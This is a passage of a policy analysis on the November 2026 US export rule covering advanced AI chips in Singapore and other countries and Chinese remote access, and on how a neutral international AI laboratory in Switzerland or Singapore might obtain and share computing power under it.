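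The best open models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures place Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, within one generation of the American frontier. The gap to unreleased models is probably larger. A lag of one generation may hardly matter for research on testing methods or on how models conceal their abilities. It matters a great deal to a laboratory that has to judge whether the newest American model is dangerous, because tests of Kimi K3 cannot show what a different model will do.

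A laboratory could develop its methods on open models and then apply them to closed models over the internet. If access ended, it would keep its methods and past results but could not check whether the developer had since changed the model. It would need the weights mainly for tests the developer's interface did not allow, and those tests would still require the developer's consent and no objection from the US government.

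## The November 2026 rule on Singapore and on remote access

Until November 2026, a laboratory in Zurich or Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy advanced American chips without a licence and let Chinese developers use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed both parts of this arrangement in one rule. It makes four main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries.
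- Wherever a data centre is, suppliers need a licence to send it advanced chips if it will give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power, or about 760 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed states in Country Group D:5.
- Chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement have fewer ways to show a foundry that their product is not a restricted AI chip.
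- BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its worldwide licence requirement.

BIS writes "super intelligence" (SI) in the rule where it used to write "AI", following an executive order on the subject. The new term does not change which chips the rule covers.

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The 90 days do not delay the rest of the rule, so a shipment to Singapore in December 2026 already needs a licence. Some press reports, such as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly applied the 90 days to the whole rule, which could be an expensive mistake for an exporter. According to Morrison Foerster, some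 shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional grace period of 30 days. The rule is "interim final", so it binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

### Licences for five countries

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The licence requirement covers chips from the United States, chips from third countries and transfers inside each country, so a company in Singapore needs a licence to sell a server to another company there. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP does not apply, so even a small order can need a licence.

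Suppliers don't need a licence to send chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. They only have to file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption depends on who owns the buyer, not on the buyer's security. An American cloud company can receive chips in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean university with stricter security has to wait for one.

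The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary could therefore extend the requirement to another country quickly, perhaps in response to a single large smuggling case.

The change for chip designers matters to a host that hopes to become less dependent on Nvidia. The rule limits how some designers can rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster explain that the effect depends on where a designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS wants more oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. A Singaporean start-up would now find it harder to have its own advanced processor made in Taiwan, even if the processor were unsuitable for training AI.

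### How the control on remote access works

In 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that using chips remotely was not an export. It said the same about using software remotely, as long as foreign users could not download the program or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

BIS has not withdrawn this advice altogether. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule substantially narrows the exclusion but does not overturn it. The rule does this by regulating the delivery of the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows when it ships them that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

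The November rule had a smaller precedent in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on certain chip sales to China but required the Chinese recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. That condition applied only to the chips sold under those licences, whereas the November rule covers data centres everywhere, including in Switzerland.

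The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre makes available to Chinese companies, not to the data centre's size. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a company in Shanghai without a licence under this control. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. About 200 of Nvidia's GB300 processors are enough, so three standard racks of 72 exceed it.

A developer can still do plenty of testing and train smaller models with 700 H100s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the base model for R1, and 700 H100s could supply that many in about five and a half months. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule began to control weights, would take them more than eleven years at 40% of their advertised speed. The threshold therefore rules out frontier training, which seems to be what BIS intended,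 although its stated aim also covers running advanced models.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a laboratory gave a Chinese company access to 500 H100s in Geneva and 500 in Zurich and ran the two sites as one system, BIS would count 15.8 million TPP. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model that way, but it could easily run copies of a finished model.

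The control also applies to chips that a data centre already has. Under the EAR, a change in an item's use within a country counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. An operator that begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold therefore needs a licence for its existing chips. Suppliers cannot rely on the *de minimis* exemption. BIS expects exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

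The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows its users. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent far more than 760 H100s abroad to rank its products. The operator would have to make sure that the retailer used them only for that purpose, because the same chips can also train a language model. The exception would not help a laboratory that tests models.

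The rule is legally weakest in its treatment of existing services. Many operators installed their chips and signed their contracts when BIS's advice was that they could serve Chinese customers. If they simply continue, it is not obvious what they are exporting or transferring. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of such arrangements significant but contestable. Operators that do not obtain a licence within 90 days will "face future export restrictions". BIS can impose these without first proving a violation in court, so an operator that needs new chips every year might comply even if its lawyers thought it would win.

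### A Geneva laboratory with an American and a Chinese user

Suppose a laboratory in Geneva has no parent company and divides its cluster between an American company and a Chinese one. At first each has 700 H100s, which puts the Chinese share at 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold. The laboratory's supplier can deliver all 1,400 chips without a licence because Switzerland is not on the list of countries and the laboratory has no Chinese parent.

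The laboratory then expands to 1,000 H100s for each company, and the Chinese share rises to 15.8 million TPP. If the supplier knows about the plan, it now needs a licence. The requirement covers chips going to a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, so it also seems to apply to the American company's 300 additional chips. If the laboratory instead moved 300 spare chips to the Chinese company, the laboratory itself would need the licence, because it would be changing their use.

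The American share does not count towards the threshold. The laboratory could give the American company 10,000 H100s without a licence, but it would need one to offer a Chinese company the same. Without a licence, it could therefore treat the two companies equally only up to about 760 H100s each. In a centre with 60,000 H100-equivalents, that would give Chinese users a little over 1% of the capacity.

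How the laboratory divides the cluster also matters. If the two companies took turns using all 1,400 chips, each would have 700 on average, but the Chinese company would sometimes have access to 22.1 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to "access", so a careful operator would assume the higher figure counts. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The laboratory could reserve 700 chips for the Chinese company and prevent that company's programs from running on any others.

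The laboratory could instead apply for the licence. BIS would review the application case by case, which is better for the laboratory than the presumption of denial that BIS applied to most exports of advanced chips to China after 2023. But BIS could attach conditions, for example on which Chinese staff may use the cluster or what records the laboratory must keep, and the Chinese company might reject them.

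### Chinese universities, ministries and visiting scientists

An AI safety laboratory might have few Chinese companies among its users. Its partners could be universities, state research institutes or ministries, and BIS is inconsistent about whether the rule covers these. Its summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, but its explanation of the new control refers to an "entity". The law firms differ too, with Morrison Foerster using "companies" and Wiley Rein using "entity".

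"Entity" would normally include a university or a ministry. A host would be unwise to rely on the narrower word, since BIS has no obvious reason to be more lenient with a Chinese state laboratory than with an online retailer. On the broader reading, the Geneva laboratory would have to add up the computing power it gave all its Chinese partners. Two universities with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

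The control probably does not cover a Chinese scientist employed by the laboratory, because it depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on anyone's nationality. The 1996 computer rule, by contrast, barred nationals of seven countries from certain machines. But if Tsinghua University in Beijing sent the scientist and received the results, the laboratory might be providing computing power for the university.

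China's membership alone would not make a joint institute founded by treaty a Chinese organisation. Suppliers might still ask who controls the institute, especially if China appointed half its board.

Tests that the laboratory runs itself are a harder case. Suppose its staff load a Chinese developer's model onto 1,000 H100s, choose the tests and send the developer a report. The developer never uses the cluster, but the control covers direct or indirect access "to or for" a Chinese organisation. One could argue that the laboratory is working for itself and the public, or that the developer is getting valuable computing power free, particularly if it uses the results to improve the model. The laboratory could keep each such test below the threshold or ask BIS for an advisory opinion first. It could also raise the question during the comment period.

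### A Singapore cluster with two successive owners

In Singapore, whether a licence is needed depends first on who owns the chips. A supplier can deliver 500 H100s without a licence for a cluster owned by an American cloud company, if the cluster has no Chinese users and the supplier files the reports. An international institute in Singapore can then rent the cluster, and neither the institute nor the cloud company needs a licence for the rental.

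If the institute wants to buy the cluster, the cloud company needs a licence to sell it. Even though the machines stay in the same room, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the recipient is no longer an American company. Suppliers also need a licence for any chips they later deliver to the institute, even for a single server to replace a broken one.

Adding Chinese users above the threshold would trigger the worldwide control, whoever the owner was. The exemption for American companies applies only to the country requirement, so the cloud company could not use it to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing. It also could not avoid the control by renting them to the institute and letting it pass them on, because indirect access counts too.

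| Cluster | Computing power for Chinese organisations | Licence needed? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 700 H100s for each company | 11.1 million TPP | No | |
| Geneva, 1,000 H100s for each company | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | The supplier for new chips, the laboratory for a change of use |
| Singapore, 500 H100s for a US cloud company | None | No, if the supplier files reports | |
| Singapore, the same cluster sold to an institute | None | Yes | The cloud company |
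| Singapore, new chips for the institute | None | Yes | The supplier |
| Singapore, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company, either owner | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | The supplier for new chips, the owner for a change of use |

The rule gives an institute in Singapore a reason to rent from an American company instead of buying. If it rented, the institute would not need to apply for a licence, but it would give up much of the independence that a neutral host is supposed to offer.

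### Switzerland and Singapore under the rule

The rule requires a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for the five named countries. The D groups cover national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes. Switzerland is in group A:5 and in none of the D groups, so the rule does not require a licence for it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, so they still need licences, as they have since 2023.

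Singapore is in Country Group A:6 and outside these D groups. The general list would have exempted it from the requirement, but BIS named it separately. This makes the difference between the two countries much larger than under the diffusion rule, which put both in the middle tier.

The new rule is in one respect stricter on small buyers in Singapore than the diffusion rule would have been. The diffusion rule would have let a Singaporean university import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, while the new rule requires a licence for sixteen. Large buyers no longer face the old ceiling on the country's imports of computing power, but they cannot know in advance how much BIS will approve.

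Chips are easier to buy in Switzerland than in Singapore, but the rule treats their use by Chinese organisations the same way in both countries. A laboratory that expected only light Chinese use would find Switzerland much easier, but it would need American permission in either country to give Chinese developers access to thousands of chips.

Switzerland could also lose this advantage. Washington could add it to the list, or lower its status in the export control system if it thought Switzerland tolerated evasion. The rule also mentions temporary export bans on the foreign companies and people involved in evasion. Traders who can no longer buy chips easily in Singapore have a new reason to set up companies in countries without a licence requirement. Swiss authorities would have to notice such companies early, since a few large cases could do Switzerland the kind of damage Singapore has suffered.

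### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

Singapore's digital development and trade ministries responded in a joint statement the next morning. They said they were talking to affected companies and to American officials, including about "trusted access" for companies in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was more specific about what Singapore could offer. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that he was willing to facilitate American checks on companies there. He thought Singapore could manage the effect on goods passing through, but was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use inside the country.

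On 17 November Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore's continued access to advanced American technology, and both wanted clear and consistent rules for legitimate business. But BIS may not have the final say. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A country or an institute that wants an exemption might therefore have to persuade several parts of the US government.

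"Trusted access" could mean faster licences, an exemption for companies that Washington has vetted, or Singapore's removal from the list. The exemption would resemble the validated end user system and would suit a bank or a university. It would suit a joint laboratory with Chinese members less well, because Washington would probably judge buyers partly by how few ties they had to China. Singapore would have to ask for terms that allowed Chinese scientists to use the machines under supervision.

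Teo could also point to the operations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have in Singapore. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Anthropic opened an office there in October and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety institutions. These exchanges don't require imported chips, but if they led to joint tests on Singapore's own machines, the institutions would need licences for new hardware.

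### Reactions in Southeast Asia, China and the industry

The other Southeast Asian governments on the list avoided openly criticising the rule. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. She did not want Thailand to become a hub for moving American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

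Indonesia and Malaysia had already been looking for missing chips. Earlier in 2026, after a request from the FBI, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. They found server racks without the graphics processors that should have been in them, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there. Three days before Washington announced the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether that was legal.

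China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning matters to a neutral host because a licence under the rule would make the host answerable to Washington for what its Chinese users did. Beijing could tell its developers and universities to stay away from any data centre that accepted such terms, which would leave the laboratory without Chinese users even though the United States had allowed it to serve them.

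Data centre operators in the region were still working out what the rule required. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was interim. Operators like Digital Realty often rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so a Singaporean customer might need a licence even for chips it installs in an American-owned building.

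CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) cites experts who expect some harm to the region's reputation and AI plans but also see a chance to strengthen oversight. Both seem plausible, because a government that can show where every imported chip is has a better case for leaving the list, but its universities have to apply for licences in the meantime.

### The gap that the rule closes

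John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy". Chinese companies had been renting the chips rather than buying them, but this makes little difference to a developer that wants to train a model, because a rented cluster does the same calculations and the developer can take the finished weights home.

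The Chinese company Tencent is a good example, although the available account is a news item reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) reports that Tencent was using thousands of Nvidia's newest chips at a site outside Osaka owned by the Japanese company Datasection. The contracts went through a third party, were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered a large part of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips. The whole arrangement was legal. Even a tenth of those chips would be several times the new threshold.

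This case also supports making the control worldwide. Japan is a close American ally with strict export controls, and no smuggling was needed. If BIS had restricted rentals only in Southeast Asia, Chinese customers could have rented more chips in Japan, Australia or Switzerland. BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing requirement for chips sent directly to Chinese companies, and its reasoning on this point is hard to fault.

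There is still an argument for allowing the rentals. A Chinese company that rents chips in Osaka depends on an operator that Washington can pressure, and its money goes to American suppliers. If the company can no longer rent enough chips, it has more reason to pay for Huawei's, over which Washington has less control. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so for the next few years restricting rentals is more likely to slow Chinese developers than to free them from American technology, but the argument for allowing rentals becomes stronger over a longer period.

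### The cost to cooperative states

The case for the list of countries is weaker. Singapore and Malaysia are now on the same list as countries that cooperated less, despite Singapore's membership of Pax Silica and Malaysia's export permits. If cooperation does not protect a government from such a requirement, other governments have less reason to spend money and political capital on cooperating.

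BIS can answer that it was judging the risk of diversion, not rewarding good behaviour. The empty racks in Indonesia and the fraud charges in Singapore show that the risk is real. A licence requirement also lets officials check the buyer before the chips leave, whereas an inspection months later may only show that they are gone. If BIS approves ordinary applications quickly, the burden on honest buyers in Singapore may be modest.

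The design of the requirement is harder to defend. The worldwide control already covers remote access, so the main purpose of the list must be to stop physical smuggling. A well-known university's order for two servers adds very little to the risk of smuggling, and an exemption for small orders, like the one in the diffusion rule, would have spared such buyers the requirement. The exemption for American companies is easier to understand, since US courts can compel them to produce records. But it favours them over local competitors, and the Super Micro indictment suggests that American companies carry a risk of diversion too.

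Both distinctions count against an international laboratory, however well it guards its machines, because it is not an American company and part of its purpose is to serve China. It would probably have to ask for its own exemption, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency received for its computers in 1996.

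## Proposals for a host that no single power can veto

Researchers and officials have been proposing international AI laboratories for about a decade. Most of the proposals describe in detail what the laboratory would do and who would belong to it, but include little about where its chips would come from.

### ICAIN and the idea of a Swiss intermediary

Switzerland already has a small international computing project. In January 2024 its foreign ministry, ETH Zurich, EPFL and several foreign partners launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. ICAIN offers computing time and expertise to researchers in countries that have little of either, particularly in Africa. It relies on existing machines such as Alps in Lugano, which uses Nvidia chips, and LUMI in Finland, which uses AMD chips. ICAIN therefore needs no import licences of its own,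 but it depends on American hardware and on the willingness of the machines' owners to share them.

The same arrangement could support joint AI research on a small scale. The November 2026 rule would limit Chinese partners to about 760 H100s' worth of computing power at each data centre. They would probably share that limit with users from other arms-embargoed countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan. ICAIN's projects are small enough that the limit should rarely affect them.

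Fischer (2022), in *US-China “Tech Decoupling”*, proposed a more political role for Switzerland, as a "tech intermediary" that starts and hosts joint projects between the United States and China on problems such as food insecurity, water shortages and renewable energy. Fischer wrote just before the chip controls of October 2022 and did not discuss where the projects would get their hardware or who would license it. These questions would hardly matter for most work on crops or water, which a university cluster could handle, but they matter much more if the two countries want to study frontier AI.

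Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, suggested an international "centre for trust" in digital technology, for which Switzerland would be a natural host. But in his interview with Ibrahim, in *China-US rivalry over artificial intelligence*, he said that Switzerland was placed in the middle tier of the diffusion rule because its neutrality worried Washington. Ireland, also neutral, was in the top tier, which counts against this explanation. If he is right, though, the neutrality that makes Switzerland attractive as a host also makes the United States less willing to supply it with chips. He named Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as competitors, and both now need American licences for advanced chips.

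The Swiss government has so far concentrated on diplomacy. In January 2026 it confirmed that it wanted to hold an AI summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). A summit needs no controlled hardware, but it would let Switzerland ask both powers which hardware they would allow a laboratory to have.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most popular model for a larger institution. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory with the same rules would have to publish the weights of its models. That would prevent anyone from vetoing the models' use, but also from withdrawing a dangerous model.

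The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and others have since used the name for quite different plans:

- LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned in 2023 for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, where researchers would build open models and study their safety. It appealed mainly to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.
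- Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined an "AI Safety Project" in 2023 that would give safety researchers computing power and access to companies' models. They warned that companies might refuse access for security reasons.
- Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium the same year. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.
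- The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European laboratory in January 2025 that trusted countries outside the European Union could join. It put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

Only American-designed chips could realistically supply clusters of this size. LAION's 100,000 chips, if they were H100s, would have used up Switzerland's entire allocation under the diffusion rule, even after Washington had doubled it. The European plan comes closest to a pool of computing power shared by middle powers. It would have no Chinese users, so the current limit on them would not affect it, but it would not be a neutral host either. The consortium would need a far-reaching agreement between the United States and China, of which chip licences would be a minor part.

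CERN is less neutral than its reputation suggests. Because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it ended its cooperation with Belarus in June 2024 and with Russia that November, excluding several hundred scientists. Its member states, which are mostly European, could decide this without Russia or Belarus because neither was a member. China would want to know in advance whether an AI laboratory's members could exclude Chinese scientists in the same way.

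### Verification bodies need fewer chips

An institution that checks whether developers are keeping an agreement could operate with much less hardware. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described one method in 2023. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, ask the developer for a record of the training run that produced the snapshots, and rerun parts of it on a cluster that both sides trusted. A mismatch would mean the record was false or incomplete.

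The inspectors would have to repeat only part of the run. Checking 0.1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²³ operations, which 700 H100s can perform in about four days at 40% of their advertised speed. A verification body in Geneva could therefore check Chinese training runs without passing the November 2026 threshold, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted these checks as computing for a Chinese company. The body would still need American chips, and the developer would still have to hand over its training records.

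### Five ways round a veto

A host that wants more protection than this could try five approaches. The table shows who outside the host country could stop each one. Under all five, the host's own government could still close the laboratory.

| Method | Who could stop it in peacetime | Who could stop it in a war between the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile chips in advance | The United States, before delivery; afterwards it could only cut off support and new supplies | Neither rival without an attack or pressure on the host |
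| Use older or non-American chips | The United States, by widening its controls before the host had bought enough | The same |
| Obtain a standing exemption | The United States, by suspending or revoking it | The United States |
| Have both rivals consent by treaty | Either rival, after the notice period | Either rival, probably at once |
| Split custody of the weights | Either rival, if both must agree; otherwise any two of the three key holders | The same, but the host might have to withhold its own key |

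### Stockpiling chips

A Swiss foundation without a Chinese parent can currently import as many advanced chips as it can pay for, provided it will not give Chinese organisations more than the threshold. While this lasts, it could buy several years' worth of hardware, which neither the United States nor China could take away once it was in Zurich.

If leading clusters continue to double in performance every nine months, a stockpile of chips loses half its relative computing power in that time. A cluster of 60,000 H100s has about 6% of the estimated computing power of the largest cluster at the end of 2026. That share would fall to 1.5% after eighteen months and about 0.4% after three years.

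The foundation's 60,000 chips would also wear out. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9%. Technicians can get many failed chips working again, but if every failure were permanent and the foundation had no spares, it would have about 37,000 working chips after five years. It could buy spare chips, power supplies and network parts with the original order.

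Software is harder to store. The foundation could keep a working copy of Nvidia's programs on an isolated network, but that copy would get no security fixes and might not run new kinds of model. Location checks are less of a problem. Members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, and a chip that stayed in Zurich would pass. A system that could disable chips remotely would be a greater danger. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch, and a stockpile bought now would predate any law requiring one.

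Buying chips early does not exempt them from the November 2026 rule, so the foundation would still need a licence to give Chinese developers more than the threshold later. If it had hidden a plan to do this from its supplier, it would have obtained the chips by deception, and a laboratory that depends on both rivals' trust could hardly recover from that.

A laboratory relying on a stockpile would gradually lose its value for frontier training, but less so for testing, because it could go on examining the models it already held and comparing new open models with them. A few years of independence would also give the Swiss government time to negotiate and reduce what Washington would gain from a sudden cut-off. But a stockpile would not protect the rest of the country from pressure. The United States could put Switzerland on the same list as Singapore, and Swiss universities and companies would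 then bear the consequences of the foundation's independence.

### Older and non-American chips

Huawei could supply a small cluster, but at a high price and with the risk of American penalties. Companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea also design AI chips, but they generally have them made in factories that use American technology, so the foreign direct product rule covers any chips above the control threshold.

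Older chips are more promising. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, well below the 4,800 at which the main control starts. Because the remote access control applies only to advanced chips, a laboratory could apparently let Chinese organisations use any number of V100s. Other parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would still apply, including the Entity List.

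About 40,000 V100s have the same rated performance as 5,000 H100s. They would use roughly 12 megawatts instead of 3.5, before cooling, and the laboratory would have to find most of them second-hand. Matching 60,000 H100s would take about 475,000 V100s, which is hardly realistic. For just running a model, memory matters more than speed. Three servers, each with eight 32-gigabyte V100s, have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek's R1 at one byte per parameter. The model would run slowly because the V100 does not directly support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses.

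A laboratory could give Chinese users 700 H100s for the most demanding work and a large pool of V100s for everything else. This would partly answer the objection that nobody can study frontier AI on V100s, which date from 2017. Chinese users would still have far less computing power than American users of the same laboratory could have, but probably enough to test published models. The United States could lower the export-control threshold, but it would then have to control chips that thousands of universities and companies already own.

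### A standing exemption like the IAEA's

The EAR already exempt some shipments to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from licence requirements. The terms are in *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. As of June 2026, suppliers could send goods and software to the agency's headquarters in Vienna and its offices in Toronto and Tokyo for use in nuclear safeguards, its checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency could take the equipment to any country if it kept control of it and returned it to one of those offices when it was no longer needed.

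An AI laboratory could adopt much of this, with a named building, an official purpose and a duty to keep control of its machines. The exemption also frees the IAEA's monitoring work from one of the EAR's controls on nuclear end uses. This is a useful precedent because a neutral AI laboratory in Switzerland mainly needs relief from an end-use control, the one on data centres with Chinese users.

But the IAEA's terms would not be enough if BIS simply copied them:

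- They cover goods and software but not technology, so they would probably not cover model weights. The exemption for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague does include some technology, for instance what inspectors see at a site or learn in training.
- They exclude certain encryption products, and BIS classifies some AI servers as encryption products.
- Nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism need BIS's permission to use certain computers, in person or remotely. BIS could easily write a similar condition for Chinese nationals.
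- Since 2022 BIS has restricted the use of licence exceptions for advanced AI chips, so a new exemption would have to name those chips expressly.

Another exemption in the same section covers "cooperating governments", a group that includes Singapore, Taiwan and most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group to which Switzerland belongs. A civil international organisation can count as a cooperating government if all its members do. A laboratory founded by Switzerland, Singapore and Japan might qualify, at least for some equipment, but it would lose this status if China joined. The eCFR lists the United Nations and the World Bank as organisations whose membership is too broad.

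American officials could fairly reply that the IAEA is a poor comparison. The agency uses its equipment to check whether countries are secretly building weapons, which directly serves American interests, and it does not rent its computers to the countries it inspects. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and a joint laboratory would be one. The laboratory's best answer would be to ask for a narrow exemption that allowed its own staff to run agreed tests on Chinese models above the threshold but did not allow Chinese developers to train models there. This would give up part of equal access, though perhaps not the part that matters most for safety.

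The United States would keep its veto even if it granted a generous exemption. BIS's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* bars anyone from using an exception once their authorisation has been suspended or revoked. Congress could make an exemption harder to withdraw by writing it into a statute, but a later Congress could repeal the statute. In a war with China, an administration would almost certainly end any exemption that helped Chinese users.

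### Consent by treaty

A treaty would bind both rivals. The United States could promise licences for the laboratory's chips and replacement parts, and China could promise to let its developers send models and its scientists travel. Either country could still leave, but only after a notice period of perhaps two years.

The fusion project ITER in southern France, whose members include both the United States and China, is an encouraging example. Under the ITER agreement, the host may not withdraw, and the other members could not withdraw in the first ten years. A member that leaves later remains responsible for its share of the construction costs. Members also supply much of the equipment. A treaty for an AI laboratory could similarly require each side to deliver chips, spare parts or money early.

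A notice period would help the laboratory only if deliveries continued during it. At the recent rate of growth, leading clusters become about six times as powerful in two years, so a laboratory that received nothing new would fall far behind before the withdrawal took effect. The treaty could require suppliers to keep spare parts in Switzerland for the whole notice period. It would also have to settle what happened to the model weights the laboratory held. The developer's government might insist that the laboratory delete them on the last day, while the laboratory would want to keep a copy to repeat its tests.

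Such a treaty would be difficult to get because it would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. Either way, BIS would have to turn the promise into licences or new rules. Both governments would probably demand an exception for essential security interests, and either could invoke it to avoid the notice period.

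A great power would probably keep such a treaty only as long as it wanted to, but the treaty would still change what a government has to do to stop the laboratory. BIS added Singapore to its list through a rule that took effect three days after its release, and it cut off Anthropic's foreign users with a letter. Under a treaty, a government that did something similar would break a promise to every other member, including its rival, and could expect China or the United States to withhold something in return. That might keep a trade dispute from spreading to the laboratory, but the arrangement would not survive a war. War does not automatically end every treaty between the countries fighting it, but neither side would keep sending AI chips to a laboratory that its enemy was using.

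### Splitting custody of the weights

Developers and their governments worry that a rival could steal weights held in Zurich. The laboratory could encrypt them and divide the key so that nobody could use it alone.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is a number *K*, smaller than a large prime number *p*. A computer chooses a random number *a* and calculates three shares:

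share *x* = *K* + *ax* (mod *p*), for *x* = 1, 2 and 3

"Mod *p*" means that only the remainder after division by *p* is kept. The three shares are points on a line, and any two of them determine it. Someone with the first two shares can calculate *K* as twice the first share minus the second. A single share gives no information about *K*, because every possible key fits it equally well.

If the United States and China each held one of three key shares and nobody held the third, both would have to agree to every use of the model. If Switzerland held the third share, any two of them could unlock the model. No single government could then block a test, but the United States and Switzerland could unlock a Chinese model without China. A Chinese developer would therefore be unlikely to deposit its model on those terms, and an American developer would have the same objection. The laboratory might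 receive fewer models as a result.

The laboratory also has to stop people from copying the weights once it has decrypted them. Nvidia's recent chips can keep a model encrypted in memory and produce a signed report of which program is running, but China would have to trust an American company's hardware and keys. The two sides could add physical protection, such as a server room with no outside connection and guards from both countries. Results would leave the room only after both sides had checked them.

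Each rival can already veto the arrangement by stopping its own developers from sending their models, and split custody that requires both to agree would keep that veto in place. A government that knows its rival cannot take the weights may be more willing to let its developers send them. Splitting the key would therefore be most useful alongside a treaty, as a way to obtain consent. It would not secure the supply of chips or the laboratory's access to a successor model. An agreement could still allow a test that both sides had approved to finish, even if one of them withheld its share of the key for the next test.

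### Cables, data centres and the Hague Conventions

A war between the United States and China would also restrict the host itself. Under Article 8 of Hague Convention V of 1907, a neutral country may leave telegraph lines, telephone lines and radio equipment open to both sides, whoever owns them. Article 9 requires the country to apply any restriction equally to both sides and to make sure that private owners do too.

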